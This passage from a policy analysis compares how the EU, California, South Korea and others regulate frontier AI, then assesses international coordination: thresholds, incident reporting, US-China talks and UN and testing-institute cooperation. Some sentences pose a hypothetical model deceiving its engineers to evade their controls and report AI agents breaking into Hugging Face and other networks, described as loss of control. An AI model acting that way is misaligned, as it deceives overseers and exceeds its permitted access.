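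Comparing American states partly avoids this problem, because they share the national rivalry with China but differ in whether they host developers. California hosts most of the leading American companies and Illinois hosts none of their headquarters, yet both have binding laws. This suggests that hosting does not prevent regulation. The comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of rivalry, though, because state governments do not run foreign or defence policy and may give the rivalry less weight than the federal government does.

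Changes over time could more clearly separate the effect of hosting frontier developers from that of US-China rivalry. If Mistral reached the frontier, France would become a host without becoming one of the two main rivals. The hosting explanation predicts that France would then resist EU duties on developers more strongly, while the rivalry explanation predicts no change. If relations between the United States and China improved while both kept their frontier developers, only the rivalry explanation would predict a change in their rules.

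## What does this mean for agreeing on safety rules internationally?

The best way for governments to agree on frontier AI safety depends on why their rules differ. If economic institutions determine each country's rules, negotiators have to work around lasting differences, whereas if elections and accidents drive the rules, differences that look permanent could disappear within months. The evidence doesn't clearly favor one cause, so the safest choice is an arrangement that would work under several possible causes.

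### Different causes, different agreements

If a country's type of economy determined its rules, a common law would be a poor goal, because some governments would have to adopt rules that did not suit their economies. Mutual recognition, in which each country keeps its own rules but accepts compliance with another country's as sufficient, would fit better. Similarly, American and European drug regulators accept each other's factory inspections, so a plant in Bavaria may not need a second visit from American inspectors. For AI, the European Commission could accept a test that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had run on a model.

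Recognising individual tests is more realistic than recognising whole laws. Japan places no binding duties on developers, so if the EU accepted compliance with Japanese rules in place of its own, a developer could avoid every European safety duty by following Japan's rules. Governments would first have to agree on a minimum standard, which is much of the work mutual recognition was supposed to avoid.

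If politics and shocks drive the rules, governments will be willing to sign an agreement only during short periods, so somebody needs to have a draft ready. Governments adopted a convention on reporting nuclear accidents only five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, helped by guidelines the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before. AI negotiators could also settle in advance what counts as an incident, what a report contains and which officials receive it. However, an agreement written in a crisis may fit only that crisis. The incidents of 2026 mostly involved hacking, so an agreement drafted in response might neglect biological weapons.

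A third possibility is that national institutions shape only the legal form of the rules. Governments could then agree on a result and leave the means to each country. For example, they might agree that no company may release a model that gives usable help with a biological weapon until an independent tester has checked the model's safeguards. The EU could enforce this through the AI Act, Japan through guidance and government contracts, and the United Arab Emirates through its ownership of companies.

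The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, a treaty about human rights and democracy, already takes this approach to private companies. A country that joins can apply the treaty's obligations directly to companies or address the risks through other suitable measures. With this flexibility, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a country has done anything. If an Emirati official stopped a release with a phone call, for example, there would be no public record. An agreement on results would therefore also need evidence that other governments could check.

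The results must also be specific. Fritz and Giardini, who run a Swiss-based database of digital regulation, compared 11 AI rulebooks paragraph by paragraph and coded 70 requirements that put the OECD's AI principles into practice. Although 47 governments had endorsed those principles, the rulebooks differed even where they pursued the same one. For instance, China and the EU both have rules against discrimination, but China's require companies to prevent ethnically discriminatory content and unfair pricing, while the EU's ban social scoring and require checks for biased training data. Fritz and Giardini recommend building links between national rulebooks rather than writing a universal one. One such link is a document in which American and Singaporean agencies matched up their voluntary AI frameworks.

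### One model under three laws

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ computing operations. That is three times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, but only 30 percent of the 10²⁶ operations at which California's frontier law and South Korea's safety duties begin to apply. If the company sells the model in the EU, it must therefore evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. It has no corresponding duties in California or South Korea.

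| Rules | Threshold | This model today | If all used 10²⁵ | If all used 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Apply, unless the developer rebuts the presumption | Apply, with the same exception | Apply only if the Commission designates the model |
| California's main duties | 10²⁶ | Do not apply | Apply if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | Do not apply |
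| South Korea's safety duties | 10²⁶ | Do not apply | Apply if the model meets two other conditions | Do not apply |

The EU's basic duties on documentation and copyright would apply in every case, because they cover general-purpose models of any size. The model could also cross California's threshold later, since that law counts computing used for further training. Another 8 × 10²⁵ operations of training would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold.

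The gap matters most for developers just behind the leaders. Schwab and colleagues place Mistral and Canada's Cohere below California's threshold on estimated computing power, so either company could have a model that faces strict duties in Europe and none in California. A common threshold would end that difference, by regulating more models if set at 10²⁵ and fewer if set at 10²⁶. Neither threshold will stay suitable for long, because developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing.

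Thresholds are probably the easiest part of these laws to align, because a number doesn't depend on a country's courts or industry associations. California and South Korea have very different economic institutions but use the same threshold, which also appeared in President Biden's 2023 order. Even with a common threshold, the three governments would still impose different duties and penalties. A developer that broke the rules would risk a fine of millions of euros in the EU and about $20,000 in South Korea.

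Incident definitions are harder to align. According to Schwab and colleagues, a 2026 comparison by Gomez and colleagues found that California's "critical safety incidents" have no direct counterpart in EU law. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires harm, such as a death, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights, while California's list includes some cases where nobody is hurt.

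If a model above all three thresholds deceives its engineers to get around their controls, and they catch it before it does any damage, the company may have to tell California within 15 days but have nothing to report under the EU's definition. If software built on the same model denies benefits to hundreds of families because of their ethnic origin, that could be a serious incident in the EU but not a critical incident in California.

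With a common definition, the company could send the same report to both governments, and officials could compare their figures. Fritz and Giardini point out that differences in deadlines, contents and recipients take up time that a company should spend on limiting the damage. Merging the current definitions would leave other gaps, though. Gomez and colleagues found no duty to report near misses, no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to count, and no procedure for escalating a case on the grounds that the harm would be irreversible.

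### Do EU rules spread without an agreement?

Governments may not need a treaty if companies apply the strictest market's rules everywhere. Scholars call this the Brussels effect when that market is the EU. It happens when making several versions of a product costs more than making one version that meets the strictest rules. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give the example of Apple, which switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them.

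Schwab and colleagues summarise a dispute over whether companies will apply the EU's AI rules outside Europe. Christoph (2026) argues that companies did this with the EU's data protection law because they had to rebuild the systems that store and process data, and then had no reason to keep a weaker system elsewhere. An AI company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents that come with it. European customers would get a full risk assessment while others got the legal minimum. Keeping two sets of documents costs little compared with building the model.

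Iradukunda (2025) replies that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself. Changing the model for each market would be expensive, so companies that sign the Code will follow it worldwide. The two positions are not far apart, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models. EU rules may eventually require changes to such models, and could then influence practice elsewhere if the EU specifies them early enough.

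Both arguments are partly right, because the AI Act's four duties for models with systemic risk differ in how easily a company can confine them to Europe:

- **Security** is the hardest to confine, since a thief who steals the model in one country can use it in any other.
- **Evaluation** is also hard to confine, because a test reveals the same dangers wherever the company runs it. The company can still choose who sees the results.
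- **Risk reduction** varies. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes it everywhere, but a company can switch a separate filter on or off by country.
- **Incident reporting** is easy to confine, because the company can send its report only to the European authorities.

A company can also delay or withhold a product in Europe. Lancieri and colleagues note that Meta and Apple have done this with AI products, citing legal uncertainty. They think a Brussels effect is unlikely in the short to medium term and expect "strategic fragmentation", in which governments insist on independence in areas such as computing infrastructure and cooperate where the benefit is clear. They wrote in 2025, when the Trump administration was removing federal safety rules, so their forecast does not account for its later move towards voluntary testing.

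Even a strong Brussels effect would bring safer products to other countries without giving their governments the power to require them. A Japanese hospital might benefit from a safeguard that a developer added for Europe, but Japanese officials could do nothing if the developer later removed it.

### What can countries without frontier developers do?

Anton Leicht (2026) doubts that these "middle powers" can do much to constrain frontier developers. In Schwab and colleagues' summary, Leicht argues that the EU's AI Act has faltered and that no international agreement can bind a US government that treats control of its AI industry as a strategic necessity. He also argues that technology rules now attract too much political attention to spread abroad quietly. He concludes that middle powers should concentrate on how people and companies use AI.

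Leicht's point about Washington looks strong after a year in which a White House request to developers interrupted AISI's access to their new models. His account of the AI Act is less convincing, because the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses but not those for frontier models, which the Commission can now enforce. Rules on how models are used would also come too late for some of the worst dangers, such as a downloadable model that helps someone make a virus.

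Larouche's report for CERRE is more hopeful. It recommends that the EU form a "credible countermodel" with Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore and similar countries, based on open trade, protection of fundamental rights and risk regulation that leaves room for innovation. Larouche thinks their policies are close enough in substance for this to work even though the EU relies on legislation and the others mostly on soft law. This approach is a version of agreeing on results and letting each country choose the form of its rules.

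The EU and those four countries together have almost 700 million people, so a developer would find it much harder to stay out of all of them. A British minister who feared losing access to the newest models would worry less if Europe and Japan applied the same rule. But one government has to adopt the rule first, and in December 2026 the British government was still rejecting compulsory tests. CERRE also wants the EU to support open-weight models to reduce the power of the largest AI companies, which would increase the number of models that regulators cannot recall. Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported the project, although Larouche alone is responsible for its conclusions.

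Middle powers could also play a more modest role as go-betweens. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that the United States and China cannot credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or promises, so countries that both trust could help. South Korea, Singapore and India could certify models, audit them and translate between different sets of rules. They would need only a few respected institutions, not a frontier developer of their own. But an auditor who depends on the developer's permission can lose access, as AISI did, so the United States and China would have to agree to give the go-between access.

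Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) at Chatham House, a London think tank, identify three obstacles to global coordination: private companies hold the data on what models can do, rivalry between states rules out binding commitments, and international institutions lack the power to enforce anything. They expect coordination to become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where it can build on existing institutions.

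The events of 2026 partly fit this forecast. AI agents crossed national borders in the summer, and in September the United States and China agreed to warn each other about incidents. But the two governments had decided to hold talks in May, before the incidents became public, and they have made no binding commitment, perhaps because the crisis was too small.

### The United States and China

The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The dialogue begun in Geneva did not continue under the next US president, according to Asia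 Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

The United States and China resumed talks because of a new model, Anthropic's Mythos. Alarm over it in both capitals led officials to discuss an emergency channel before Trump's visit to China in May (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). In September the United States proposed a system of incident alerts and kept its export controls on chips out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Days later, the two governments agreed to set up the channel and hold another round of talks in November, although the summit produced no major breakthroughs (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

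The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council calls them the "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). That difference is harmless, but a disagreement about which incidents are serious would not be. Before the talks, one analyst expected the two sides to start with basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). By mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

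The dialogue is also meant to cover methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, however, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation and rejected global rules, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He described the agreement in a television interview, so its exact terms are unclear, but it would not affect what a company must do before it releases a model.

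The incident channel can operate despite the differences between the two countries' laws and political systems, because an official can send a warning without changing any domestic rule. It does not end their rivalry. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Each government can also warn only about incidents it knows of. No federal AI law requires American developers to report incidents to the government, so if a company did not disclose that an agent had entered a Chinese hospital's network, American officials might not know to send a warning. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

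### Summits, the UN and the testing institutes

Britain held the first global AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and Geneva will host the next one in 2027. CERRE observes that the summits' official titles moved from "safety" to "action" and then to "impact", which suggests that safety became less central. Attendance grew from about 100 at Bletchley to more than 1,000 in Paris, according to GIGA (2025), a German research institute. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement. Their shared type of economy does not explain this well, because the other four countries that Hall and Soskice class as liberal market economies (Australia, Canada, Ireland and New Zealand) all signed.

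The summits include companies as well as governments, which helps because private developers hold most of the information. The summit statements create no legal duties, which avoids differences in legal form but leaves each government free to do nothing. The global code that Britain has promised for its G20 presidency might be more specific but would probably also be voluntary.

The United Nations General Assembly, which includes nearly every country, set up a scientific panel on AI with 40 independent experts in August 2025. The panel published a preliminary report on July 1, 2026, days before governments were due to hold their first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). By November, new co-chairs were preparing a second Dialogue, according to Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI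 to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises it. The brief defines loss of control as people being unable to count on steering, limiting or shutting down an AI system that acts on its own. Negotiators could start from that definition to draw up a common list of incidents. The panel also found that the challenge is shifting from models to agents, which is awkward for laws based on training computation. An agent can become more dangerous when its owner gives it new tools or internet access, even if the underlying model stays the same.

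The panel works around differences in state capacity by giving governments with no testers of their own the same evidence as Britain or the United States, but it does not reduce disagreement over what to do with that evidence. Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) finds no consensus among governments and companies on the risks, the safeguards or who should set them. CERRE adds that UN forums have limited influence because private companies develop most of the technology and do not always take part. Governments would also have to ratify and carry out any UN treaty, including the American government, which rejected global rules in November.

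Cooperation between testing institutes requires less political agreement. In 2024, ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and South Korea, launched a network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members can compare methods and run joint tests whether their countries rely on statutes or voluntary agreements, and small institutes can learn from larger ones. Such cooperation is also the most practical route to mutual recognition, because officials are more likely to trust a foreign test if their own experts helped design it.

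The network does not connect the two countries with the most capable developers, because China was not among the founding members. Its members still have very different legal powers, and membership gave AISI no right to see the models it lost access to in September.
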